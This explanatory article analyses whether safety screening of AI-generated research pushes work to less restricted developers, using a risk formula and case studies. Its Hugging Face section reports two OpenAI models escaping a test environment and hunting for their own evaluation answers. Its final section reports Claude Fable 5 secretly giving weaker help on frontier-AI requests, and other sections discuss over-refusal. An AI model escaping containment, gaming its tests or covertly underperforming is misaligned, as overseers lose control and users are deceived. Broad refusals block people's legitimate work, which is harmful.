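# Displacement of automated AI research to less restricted developers and countries

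## Screening AI-generated research and what displacement means

Displacement occurs when safety screening stops AI research in one place and someone then does it elsewhere under weaker controls. AI agents now produce papers, proofs and software in large numbers, and a small part of that output could help people do harm, for instance by weakening encryption or making a pathogen easier to build. Developers therefore check some research before it leaves their systems and refuse some research requests outright. Critics of strict screening argue that it raises total risk by sending valuable work to laboratories, countries or privately run models with weaker safeguards. Economists call a similar problem in environmental law "leakage". For example, a cement plant that closes under a strict emissions rule may reopen across the border, where the rule is looser.

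### How automated research runs

In automated research, AI agents do most of the work, from choosing experiments to writing the paper, proof or code. An agent here is a language model running in a loop with tools. It can read and write files, search the web and run programs, and it uses the result of each step in the next.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a machine-learning research pipeline of six agents and a coding tool. The first agent combines two published papers into a research idea. The next turns the idea into hypotheses that an experiment could falsify, and names the datasets and the measures of success. A planning agent breaks these into tasks, and the coding tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, writes the programs and runs them on cloud machines. An evaluation agent then checks whether the experiment tested the stated hypothesis and whether the statistics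 are sound. If either check fails, a revision agent can send the project back to an earlier stage. If both pass, the last agent outlines a paper, and Claude Code writes it section by section. In the one project that reached publication, people chose the field, approved the experimental plan, supplied access credentials and edited the text.

Each stage of that pipeline saves a file to a shared folder: the idea, hypotheses, plan, code, logs, results and outline. Screening only the paper could miss harmful material in these files. For example, a paper can be cautious even though its code carries out the dangerous step for anyone who runs it.

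AI research in mathematics needs a simpler setup because there are no experiments to run. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased internal model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, that the papers fall into 372 families of results, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used roughly as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

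Costs vary enormously from one problem to another. For an earlier batch of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding all the solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens, the units of text by which developers bill for model use. The company's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, took a far larger effort. In a statement quoted in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI said the search took 88 hours and formal checking another 17. Across all the problems in that effort, the agents sent 4.9 million messages and produced about 300 billion tokens. Willison estimated that this many tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI used an internal model whose true cost is unknown. These differences matter for displacement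 because many people could afford to look again for a result that costs a few hundred dollars to find, if they had a good enough model.

### The release check

The safeguards for the October release addressed whether the mathematics was correct. OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step, and set up procedures for revisions and citations. Less than a day after publication, it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on.

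The announcement doesn't describe any check for hazards, which is separate from a check for errors because a correct proof can still be dangerous to publish. Nobody would expect a hazard check for most pure mathematics, but there are exceptions. OpenAI's earlier ten results included work on lattice cryptography, which underlies many encryption schemes meant to resist quantum computers. Errors can be fixed after release. OpenAI could correct its sign error in public, and Constantin notes that the company keeps every earlier version of each paper available. That is good practice for errors, but it would leave a hazardous method available to anyone who wanted it, so a hazard check has to come before release.

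The simplest complete version of the check has three steps, which a hypothetical project can illustrate. Suppose a university group asks a developer's agents to devise a method for designing small proteins that bind to a chosen target and keep their shape without refrigeration. The group wants the proteins for diagnostic kits in clinics without cold storage. After a few days the agents return a paper, a program and a list of candidate proteins. The project and everyone involved in it are benign.

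1. An automated classifier, a model that scores material for signs of danger, goes through the paper, the program and the list. Anything above a set score goes to a person. Here the program scores high, because software that designs a protein to bind one target could perhaps design one to bind another, including something in the human body that ought to be left alone.

2. A human reviewer with the right training looks at what the classifier flagged. The reviewer has to judge how much the material would help someone who meant harm, beyond what textbooks and published software already offer, and whether the risky part can come out without ruining the rest.

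3. The developer then chooses among four outcomes. It can release everything. It can redact, for example by publishing the paper and holding back the program. It can restrict sharing to vetted laboratories, an arrangement known as trusted access. Or it can withhold the work altogether.

The check can let dangerous research through (a missed hazard) or hold back research that would have been safe to release (over-withholding). Over-withholding happens to the protein project under full withholding and, in part, under redaction.

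A hypothetical example at the volume of the October release shows how trying to catch more hazardous papers can lead to withholding more safe ones. Suppose five of 722 papers are hazardous, and a classifier catches 80% of hazardous papers but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. It flags four of the five hazardous papers and about 36 of the 717 safe ones, and misses one hazardous paper. Reviewing the 40 flagged papers at two hours each takes 80 hours, compared with 1,444 hours for the whole batch, which is why the classifier comes first. Lowering the classifier's threshold might catch the fifth hazardous paper, but it could also raise the false alarm rate to 20%, which would send about 143 safe papers to reviewers. If reviewers, unsure and short of time, withhold a quarter of the safe papers they read, the lower threshold increases the number wrongly withheld from nine to about 36.

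Developers are also more likely to notice when they release a hazardous paper than when they withhold a safe one. A missed hazard may come to light when someone misuses it, and the developer takes the blame. Withholding a safe paper causes no incident and draws no complaint, except perhaps from whoever requested it. A developer that judges its screening only by the harm it can observe will therefore tend to set the threshold too strictly without realizing it.

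### Output screening and access screening

The check just described is output screening, in which the developer decides whether to release research that already exists. Access screening comes earlier. The developer checks what users ask a model to do, and refuses or reroutes some requests. Rerouting often means using a fallback, a less capable model that answers in place of the one the user chose. Under access screening, the university group might never have received a paper, because its first message, which contained the words "protein" and "bind", might have been refused.

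Most evidence on displacement concerns access screening or national rules on what companies may sell and publish. Much less concerns finished AI research that a developer held back at release. This gap matters because screening access and screening finished research affect different people, in different positions. A refused user has a project and a reason to finish it, has spent almost nothing so far, and can paste the same prompt into a rival's product in a minute.

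What happens after output screening blocks a result depends on who wanted the research. If a customer commissioned it, as in the protein example, the customer knows what question the agents answered and may have seen some of the work. That customer resembles a refused user, so findings about refused users probably apply fairly well. But the 722 manuscripts had no outside customer, since OpenAI chose the problems and ran the model itself. If it had withheld one of the papers, no user would have had a blocked project to take elsewhere, and quite possibly nobody outside the company would have known the work existed. A high rate of switching among refused users is weak evidence about that case.

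### The displacement argument

The case against strict screening is a chain of five claims:

1. Screening stops some work.
2. Someone still wants that work done.
3. They have somewhere else to do it.
4. Controls are weaker there.
5. The risk this adds is greater than the risk that screening removed.

Each claim can fail separately. Screening may stop less than it appears to, as when a redacted paper tells a competent reader enough to rebuild the missing program. Demand may vanish if the university group was only mildly curious and had three other projects waiting. The work may also have nowhere else to go. In October 2026 nobody outside OpenAI could put a problem to the model that wrote the 722 manuscripts, so a mathematician who wanted equivalent work would have had to find an equivalent model. The month before, an advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study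 had warned of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field", in a passage that Constantin quotes. A wide gap of this kind weakens the displacement argument, because work can move elsewhere only if another model can do it.

Whether controls are weaker elsewhere is an empirical question about each place. A rival laboratory may be stricter about proteins and more relaxed about software.

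The argument depends mostly on the last claim, that screening makes matters worse, and people often assume it follows from the earlier ones. If all the stopped work moved, and the destination handled it exactly as an unscreened first developer would have, screening would achieve nothing except inconvenience. That would be a fair complaint, but total risk would be unchanged. To show that screening makes matters worse, a critic must also show either that each hazardous project does more harm at the destination than if the first developer had simply released it, or that a less careful developer gains users, revenue, data or skill. How this extra harm compares with the hazards that screening does stop depends partly on the displacement rate, the share of stopped work that moves.

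Benign projects matter to the argument because of that second route. The protein method is no more dangerous on a careless company's servers than on a careful one's, but the careless company gains a paying customer and some practice in biology. Over-withholding could therefore raise risk even when every project it stops is harmless, though only to the extent that those gains make later, dangerous work easier.

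### Three destinations

Research that is stopped can move to another laboratory, another country, or an open-weight model running on the researcher's own machines. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters.

The smallest displacement is to another AI developer. The university group opens an account with one and submits the same request. The new developer still operates the model, keeps logs and can close the account, so it can see the work and could intervene. How much protection is lost depends on what that developer looks for.

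Moving research to another country changes which government can intervene. The group might hand the project to collaborators abroad, where the law requires less of developers, or a developer might move its own research there. Choosing a location for its lighter rules is called regulatory arbitrage, and it can happen without anyone switching models.

When an open-weight model runs on the department's own computers, there is no operator between the user and the model, so nobody else sees the prompts or results. The model's original developer cannot switch the copy off. The only screening comes from the model's training, which the user may be able to undo, and from any checks the user chooses to add. This arrangement is mostly a convenience for the protein group, but its privacy would attract someone with bad intentions.

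These destinations overlap in practice. A researcher in Europe who downloads a Chinese model and runs it at home is using another laboratory's work, made under another country's rules, on a private machine. Which of these facts matters depends on the control, since a licence requirement does not bind developers in other countries and account monitoring cannot track how a model is used after it is downloaded.

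### What does not count as displacement

Suppose the developer withholds the protein method and the university group learns of it. The work is displaced if a member of the group then rebuilds the method with one of the alternatives above, even if a weaker substitute model makes the result worse than the original.

The group might equally give up, and the clinics would go on using refrigerated kits. Losing the benefit of the new kits is a real harm and an argument against over-withholding, but it isn't displacement, because the careless developer gains nothing.

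The group might instead appeal, wait four months for trusted access, and receive the program under conditions. The work is then late but stays under the first developer's controls throughout. A slow appeals process may still cause displacement, because people can lose patience and take their work elsewhere.

The case hardest to distinguish from displacement is a result that others would have found anyway. Suppose a company in another country has never heard of the university group, works on the same method for a year, and publishes it. The company would have published whatever the first developer did, so this is not displacement, though an outside observer who sees a withheld method reappear under looser rules may call it that. Activity has been displaced only if it would not have happened at the destination had the first developer released the work.

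News of a result can make even this test hard to apply. OpenAI says it began its Navier–Stokes effort on September 1, 2026, after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems, including Navier–Stokes, had been solved. Willison recounts that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had by then spent almost a year on related problems without yet publishing. OpenAI had its proof by September 5. The company says it saw none of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, and nobody had screened anything, so this was not displacement. But it suggests that merely hearing that a withheld finding exists can prompt people elsewhere to search for it. Such a search would be partly a consequence of the withholding and partly something that might have happened anyway.

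These distinctions change the measured displacement rate. Suppose ten projects like the protein method are withheld. Researchers abandon four, wait out the delay on two and move three to places with weaker controls, while an unrelated team independently publishes the tenth. The displacement rate is 30%. An observer who counts every withheld method that later appears under looser rules will include the unrelated team's publication and report 40%. An observer who asks only the researchers still pursuing their projects will leave out the four abandoned ones and find that three in five moved.

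## When displaced research leaves total risk higher

A displacement rate of 30% is not enough to determine whether screening did any good. That also depends on how much hazard the screen caught, how many projects it stopped, and what resulted from the work that moved. Critics sometimes claim that strict screening leaves the world less safe than a moderate screen would, and sometimes that it leaves the world less safe than no screen. A short formula shows how much these two claims differ.

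### Building the formula

If the developer releases a whole batch of finished research, such as the 722 manuscripts, without a hazard check, we can set the resulting risk to 1. We can then express other risks as fractions or multiples of it, without estimating how dangerous the batch is in absolute terms.

A screen catches some share q of the hazard, measured by expected harm, which can differ from the share of hazardous papers it catches. A screen that catches a practical attack on a common encryption scheme but misses four minor hazards might have a q close to 1. If everything the screen caught disappeared for good, the remaining risk would be 1 − q.

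Screening catches a share q of the harm, but some of that harm returns. Other developers do a share r of the stopped work under weaker controls, and each hazardous project they do causes k times the harm it would have caused if the first developer had released it. The returning harm is therefore q × r × k. Adding the 1 − q that screening missed gives total harm of 1 − q(1 − rk), relative to no screening. With r = 0.3 and k = 0.8, for example, rk is 0.24, so 24% of the harm that screening caught returns.

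The last term counts every stopped project, hazardous or harmless. If the screen stops a share w of all projects, a share wr of the batch moves elsewhere. Each of those projects adds some risk, b, by giving a less careful developer users, revenue, data or skill. Total risk is then:

**R = 1 − q(1 − rk) + wrb**

Screening backfires outright when R exceeds 1.

A b of 1 means that a displaced project, by strengthening its new host, adds as much risk as the average project in the batch would have caused on release. That average is low because most projects are harmless. In the earlier hypothetical batch, with five equally hazardous papers among 722, about 144 displaced projects at b = 1 would add as much risk as one hazardous paper.

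### The direct route: hazardous work done elsewhere

Suppose for now that displaced work does not strengthen its host, so b is zero. Screening then raises total risk only if rk exceeds 1. This condition does not depend on q, but q does affect how much screening raises or lowers the risk.

Since r is a share, it cannot exceed 1, so even if every stopped project moved, k would have to be above 1 for total risk to be higher. At r = 0.3, a hazardous project would have to do more than 3.3 times as much harm at the destination as it would have done if the first developer had released it without any check.

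This condition is hard to meet because unscreened release is already a bad outcome. A published method is available to everyone, including the careless laboratory that might otherwise have had to rediscover it. The critic claims that the careful laboratory should have screened less or not at all, so it doesn't help the critic that a careless laboratory looks much worse than a careful one that screens its work.

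Climate economists use a version of the same threshold. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, defines carbon leakage as the rise in emissions outside the countries that adopt a climate policy, divided by the fall inside them. Because this ratio measures emissions and not factories, its closest counterpart here is rk. A ratio above 100% means the policy has raised global emissions. *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (Babiker, 2005) reports leakage as high as 130% in a model where a few large firms compete strategically, larger plants have lower unit costs, and buyers treat one country's steel as a perfect substitute for another's.

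The IPCC considered such outcomes unlikely in practice. Two other models in its review put leakage near 11%. Industries that can easily move abroad account for only 15–20% of industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions, governments tend to exempt or protect them, and transport costs favour local production. Transport costs do not keep AI research local, since sending a prompt abroad is almost free, but trusted access is similar to the exemptions. The climate work therefore shows that relocation alone can make a policy backfire, but it gives little indication of how likely this is for AI.

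When the first developer would have published the research, k exceeds 1 only if the destination adds some danger that publication lacks. For example, the destination's agents might carry out a hazardous experiment under weak containment when the original paper would only have described it, or thieves might take working files that the first developer would never have released. The value of k can be higher when a customer commissioned the work, because the first developer would have released the result only to that customer, whose later requests it could still watch. The developer loses this oversight if the customer turns to an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that nobody can centrally monitor such models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that their safeguards are much easier to remove than a closed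 model's.

Other features of the destination reduce k below 1. A weaker model may fail at the dangerous step, or take long enough that defenders can prepare. The size of this effect depends on how far the alternatives lag. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the gap between open-weight and leading closed models at less than a year and shrinking. Rules at the destination may also be stricter than critics assume. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will send AI development to places with little oversight, noting that China has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023, including security assessments before deployment.

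The displacement rate is also unlikely to be the same for everyone. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), which deals with AI-generated sexual imagery made without the subject's consent, disputes the argument that one company's safeguards are pointless once another company has released a model without them. It compares the situation to piracy, where obstacles deter casual users but determined ones still find what they want. If that holds for research, r is well below 1 on average but higher for the people it is most important to stop. Suppose r is 0.6 for hazardous projects and 0.3 for the rest. A screen with q = 0.80 would then leave a direct risk of 0.58, compared with 0.39 if r were 0.3 for all projects. The screen would give much less protection, but it would still be far from increasing total risk.

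Some versions of the displacement argument claim only this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access without offering supervised alternatives "may displace risks rather than reduce them", as activity moves from partly auditable settings to places with minimal oversight. Taken literally, this means that rk is close to 1 and screening barely changes total risk.

### The indirect route: a stronger careless developer

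Displaced benign work, such as the university group's protein method, does no direct harm. So if r stays fixed, a critic who objects that strict screening stops too much safe research has to base the argument on b.

The best-known argument for a large b comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI developer's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy gives this as a reason for dropping the company's promise to meet certain safety standards regardless of what competitors do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the same account of the company's reasoning.

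Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen". Its argument also concerns a developer that stops building models, which would change developers' competitive positions far more than losing a few dozen research projects. The argument applies to screening only if refusing requests makes the careful developer lose a meaningful part of its business, for example because a laboratory moves all its work to a rival after one refusal.

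*Shadow Banking and Bank Capital Regulation* (Plantin, 2014) offers a more developed model of the mechanism, in banking. A regulator can watch licensed banks but not the "shadow" market where they can also fund their loans. When the regulator makes licensed banks hold more capital, they shift funding into the shadow market. This has two bad effects in the model. Banks transfer more risk for each dollar they raise there, which resembles a high k. The tighter rule also makes the shadow market easier to trade in and so a better alternative to the regulated one, which resembles b.

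Plantin concludes that the best capital requirement is typically lower than it would be under perfect enforcement. This is an argument for moderate rules over strict ones, but not for abolishing them. The result also depends on how risk spreads between the regulated and unregulated sectors. The whole system can become safer even as the unregulated sector grows, if the safety gain in the regulated sector is large enough.

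For some research, b may be negative, because withholding a finding about how to build better AI also keeps it from careless developers. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from what the leader has learned. In a scenario where the leader pauses for a year, halving the rate at which its knowledge spreads lowers the global probability of catastrophe from 29% to 25%. These figures come from assumed inputs, but they suggest that the usual argument overlooks the possibility that displaced customers may strengthen a careless developer less than the withheld papers would have. This applies only to output screening of research that is useful for building AI. If a university group is refused help with protein research and goes to a rival developer, the refusal withholds nothing that would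 have helped the rival build AI.

Rivals' reactions to restraint add to the uncertainty. In a companion model of competing companies, Gan (2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*) finds that when one company slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize for winning is large enough relative to the rest of what they stand to gain, and speed up if it is smaller. A careful developer's restraint could therefore make its competitors either more or less dangerous.

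### Strict, moderate and no screening compared

A worked example makes the stakes clearer. All of its inputs are illustrative, chosen to show how the formula behaves. Set r = 0.3 and k = 0.8, and compare two screens:

- Moderate screening catches 80% of the hazard and stops 5% of projects (q = 0.80, w = 0.05). Total risk is 0.392 + 0.015b.
- Strict screening catches 85% of the hazard and stops 25% of projects (q = 0.85, w = 0.25). Total risk is 0.354 + 0.075b.

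| Strengthening effect (b) | Moderate screening | Strict screening | No screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 8.6 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.57 | 1.25 | 1 |

With no strengthening effect, strict screening is slightly safer than moderate screening. It becomes worse than moderate screening once b passes about 0.63, but worse than no screening only once b passes about 8.6. Between those values, the developer should relax its screen but not drop it. Moderate screening is worse than none only when b is above about 40.

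The two thresholds for strict screening are far apart because they divide different amounts of hazard by different numbers of projects. Strict screening is worse than moderate when

b > (extra hazard caught ÷ extra projects stopped) × (1 − rk) ÷ r

and worse than nothing when

b > (all hazard caught ÷ all projects stopped) × (1 − rk) ÷ r.

Moving from the moderate screen to the strict one catches another 5% of the hazard by stopping another 20% of projects, a ratio of 0.25. Overall, the strict screen catches 85% of the hazard by stopping 25% of projects, a ratio of 3.4. Most of the benefit comes from the first few projects a good screen stops, so a developer's screening can be justified overall even if the last tightening did more harm than good.

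In the batch of 722, moderate screening would stop about 36 papers and displace roughly 11 of them, while strict screening would stop about 180 and displace roughly 54. Strict screening would displace 43 more projects than moderate screening and would reduce direct harm further by about a fifth of the harm from one hazardous paper. It would be worse than moderate screening if every 230 or so displaced projects strengthened careless developers enough to do as much harm as one hazardous paper. It would be worse than no screening if every 17 or so did that much harm.

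Nobody has measured b for AI research, so it is hard to know whether it is above or below 0.63 for a real screen. A company with millions of customers would gain almost nothing from 43 more projects, but a small biology start-up might gain a lot. The thresholds also fall as the displacement rate r rises. If r is 0.1, strict screening is worse than moderate screening when b exceeds 2.3, and worse than no screening when b exceeds 31. If r is 0.6, the thresholds are about 0.22 and 2.9.

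In one model, a different kind of restraint crosses the higher threshold. In Gan's scenario with the follower racing ahead, a monthly cap on risk in the leading country lowers the probability that its own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65% if the follower is left out of the model. Once the follower is included, the cap raises the global probability from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in development, when systems are most dangerous, and lets a less careful follower catch up. Another rule, which keeps research at 5% of computing power throughout and raises the share for safety, lowers the global probability to 41%.

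This comes closest to a modelled case in which restraint is worse than no restraint, but it concerns the pace of development and depends on the assumption that all danger ends when the first country reaches the final level of capability. If the follower's danger continues after that, the probability is 99% with or without the cap, so the cap no longer makes things worse.

### Where the formula is too simple

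The worked example keeps r at 0.3 for both screens, although a stricter screen may well drive more people away. A researcher who gets one false alarm a year might just rephrase the request, but with one every week they might open an account elsewhere and get used to it. The IPCC describes a comparable pattern in a model of the cement industry, where leakage rises with the price of carbon permits.

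If strict screening raises r even slightly, from 0.30 to 0.36, it loses its entire advantage over moderate screening, even without any contribution from b. At r = 0.5, its direct risk is 0.49, well above the moderate screen's 0.39 but still less than half the risk of unscreened release. This qualifies the earlier point about over-withholding, because blocking safe work can do direct damage if it leads people to use a less careful service and some of them then take hazardous projects there.

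The displacement rate also depends on what other developers do. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a systematic review, finds that forecasts of leakage are typically lower where a scheme covers more of the world's emissions. Screening by most leading laboratories should likewise leave displaced research fewer places to go. A rule's effect also depends on which companies it covers, not just how strict it is. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the companies that create general-purpose AI and the specialists that adapt it. In that model, a weak safety standard can backfire when it binds only the specialists, while appropriate standards on both groups can improve both safety and performance.

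A more serious problem is that the formula adds up expected harms, and the most feared harms may not be additive. Suppose ten groups independently want the same dangerous finding, and each has a 30% chance of producing it elsewhere after a refusal. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. If the first success does all the damage, because others can then copy the result, the effective r is 0.97. With k still at 0.8, a screen that catches 80% of the hazard leaves a total direct risk of about 0.82, compared with 0.39 in the example. Screening still reduces risk, but by much less than one would estimate from an average displacement rate.

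Averages can also obscure which hazards the screen misses. If one paper accounts for 90% of the danger in a batch, an expected q of 0.80 might mean that the screen usually catches that paper but occasionally lets it through. If the resulting disaster would be irreversible, a developer could reasonably accept a lot of over-withholding to reduce the chance of missing that paper, even if strict screening is slightly worse on average.

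R leaves out the benefits of research that never gets done. In the example, people abandon or delay 70% of the projects that screening stops, which is about 25 of the 722 papers under moderate screening and 126 under strict screening. The developer has to weigh those lost benefits separately, because they aren't a safety risk of the kind R measures.

Lost defensive research, however, belongs in the total because it would have reduced risk. Screens are likely to catch much of it, since attacking software and repairing it both start with finding a flaw. Suppose a screen stops defensive projects at the same rate as others, and that displaced projects still protect people. Strict screening then loses 17.5% of the batch's protective value, and moderate screening loses 3.5%. With b at zero, strict screening leaves more total risk than moderate screening once the defensive work in the batch would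 have removed risk equal to about 27% of the batch's own hazard. More displacement reduces this loss, because defensive tools built elsewhere still protect people.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) analyses the related choice of whether to release a model's weights or keep the model under controlled access. When a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, controlling access leaves that state's capability unchanged and takes a useful tool away from defenders. Control is then worthwhile only if the opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses it prevents outweigh the lost protection. In Commey's analysis, harm also grows faster than the gap between attackers and defenders, so strengthening attackers while weakening defenders can do more damage than the two changes would separately.

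Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was the best of four policies in 18% of them. That share fell to 8% when the assumptions ranged more narrowly and rose to 32% when they ranged more widely. In all three sets, releasing the weights with safeguards built in was most often the best policy.

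## What researchers do when a model refuses them

A refused user can reword the request, settle for a weaker model from the same developer, apply for trusted access, give up, or take the work elsewhere. The displacement rate, r, depends on how often people take the work elsewhere. The evidence on that choice is patchy, and one of the most detailed accounts of a single switch comes from a security team.

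### Hugging Face and the blocked log analysis

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The agent then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Afterward, the company had a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions.

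Hugging Face used language-model agents to rebuild the intrusion's timeline from the log, work out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own servers. The agents finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

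This was displacement to a model that no outside operator was monitoring. It is less clear that the move made anyone less safe. The work was defensive, so moving it created no direct hazard, and Hugging Face would have understood the attack more slowly without another model. Z.ai gained little directly, since users can run a downloaded model without sending its maker fees or data, but it did gain publicity. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that the switch drew even more attention than the attack.

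The refusal probably caused Hugging Face to switch from hosted models to one on its own servers. The company says the switch also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, from leaving its systems, but if that had been its main concern, it would have started with its own servers.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model before an incident, one they can run themselves, both to avoid being locked out and to keep sensitive data in-house. A team that follows this advice will go straight to the open-weight model next time and never be refused, which will make the two motives harder to separate. Anyone who measured displacement by following up refused requests would miss that team's work, even though an earlier refusal had caused the displacement.

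The company adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it passed its feedback to the providers. But Forlini quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI and crypto czar, as seeing "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". Sacks's conclusion would follow only if the people the safeguards are meant to stop could switch as easily as Hugging Face, which had the servers and expertise to run a large model at short notice. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". He has first-hand knowledge, but he also runs a business that depends on open models and has opposed restrictions on them.

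The intrusion came from two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, that had escaped a test environment and searched for the answers to their own evaluation, according to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026). Sherman points out that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the models that refused. Such a ban could lower the displacement rate, but here it would have done so by taking a useful tool away from the victim of an attack.

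### Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards

Hugging Face was a single company with an urgent job, but the safeguards on a widely used model affect far more people. Those on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 changed several times in 2026. Anthropic launched Fable on June 9 alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for vetted users. Classifiers checked each request to Fable. If they flagged a request as cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, it went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and the user saw a notice.

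Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) says that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Fable could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and Anthropic's tests indicated that it could give significant help to someone developing a weapon. Requests for that kind of help are hard to tell from ordinary research requests. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Refining the classifier that blocks queries would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so Anthropic used a very broad one and accepted many false alarms.

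The August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. The update mostly helped clinicians and people with questions about lab results, symptoms or coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic said that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, so the update would not have helped the university group with the protein project.

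Professional biologists have seen little change in Fable since then. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September, says that the 85% cut applies to elementary biology and medical questions, and that life sciences research and development still goes to the Opus models. That release changed cybersecurity more. Fable 5.1 could search for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them, and Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) still describes Fable as having strong biology safeguards and tells biomedical organizations to apply for Mythos.

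Falling back to Opus gives a blocked user less reason to leave than a flat refusal would. Opus answers in the same conversation, and the work stays under Anthropic's controls. A student with a question about enzymes would barely notice the change of model, but a biologist who came to Fable for new hypotheses would lose most of the reason for using it. In blinded comparisons that Anthropic ran before the launch, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time.

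These safeguards affect automated research more than ordinary chat. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an agent could trigger a block by opening a virology paper its user never mentioned. The automatic switch to Opus works only in Anthropic's own apps. Programs that call Fable through the API, the interface for other software, get a refusal instead unless their owners have set up a fallback, so a research pipeline without one would stop at that step.

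### How often outside testers met a refusal

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers triggered them much more often in some fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collects results from the first version of the safeguards.

| Tester | Material | Share refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
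|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Ten tests of economically useful tasks | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures are compatible with Anthropic's. Most Fable users never ask about biology, so the average block rate across all sessions can be low even if Fable blocks biologists almost every time. The rate within a field matters more for displacement than the average, because biologists are the ones deciding whether to leave.

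The 35% figure is the most relevant to automated research because Agents' Last Exam consists of long tasks whose results can be checked. Long tasks give a classifier many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged 1% of steps, each independently, a 40-step task would have a 33% chance of being interrupted at least once.

The same test gives a rough idea of how much a fallback lowers performance. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards had diverted responses to Opus 4.8, although those tasks may also have been harder. Across all tasks, Fable scored 22.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%, so a researcher who switched to OpenAI would not have lost any performance on this measure.

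Opus did much better on exam questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI recorded 93% accuracy when Opus answered the questions Fable refused, and 56% when refusals counted as wrong answers. This implies that Opus correctly answered more than a third of all the questions after Fable refused them. Researchers with those questions would have had no reason to turn to another developer's model.

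All of these rates predate the August and September changes. Biology teachers are presumably blocked less often now, but people designing proteins may still be blocked almost as often as before.

### Limits on AI development

Fable 5 also launched with a hidden restriction. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original system card, the document in which Anthropic reports a model's tests and safeguards. The card described "new interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about developing frontier language models, including requests about the infrastructure for training a model across many machines and the design of specialized chips. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, explains that the model would still answer such requests, but less well than it could, and would not tell the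 user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company worried its help would speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Critics expect the opposite, that refusals will strengthen careless developers.

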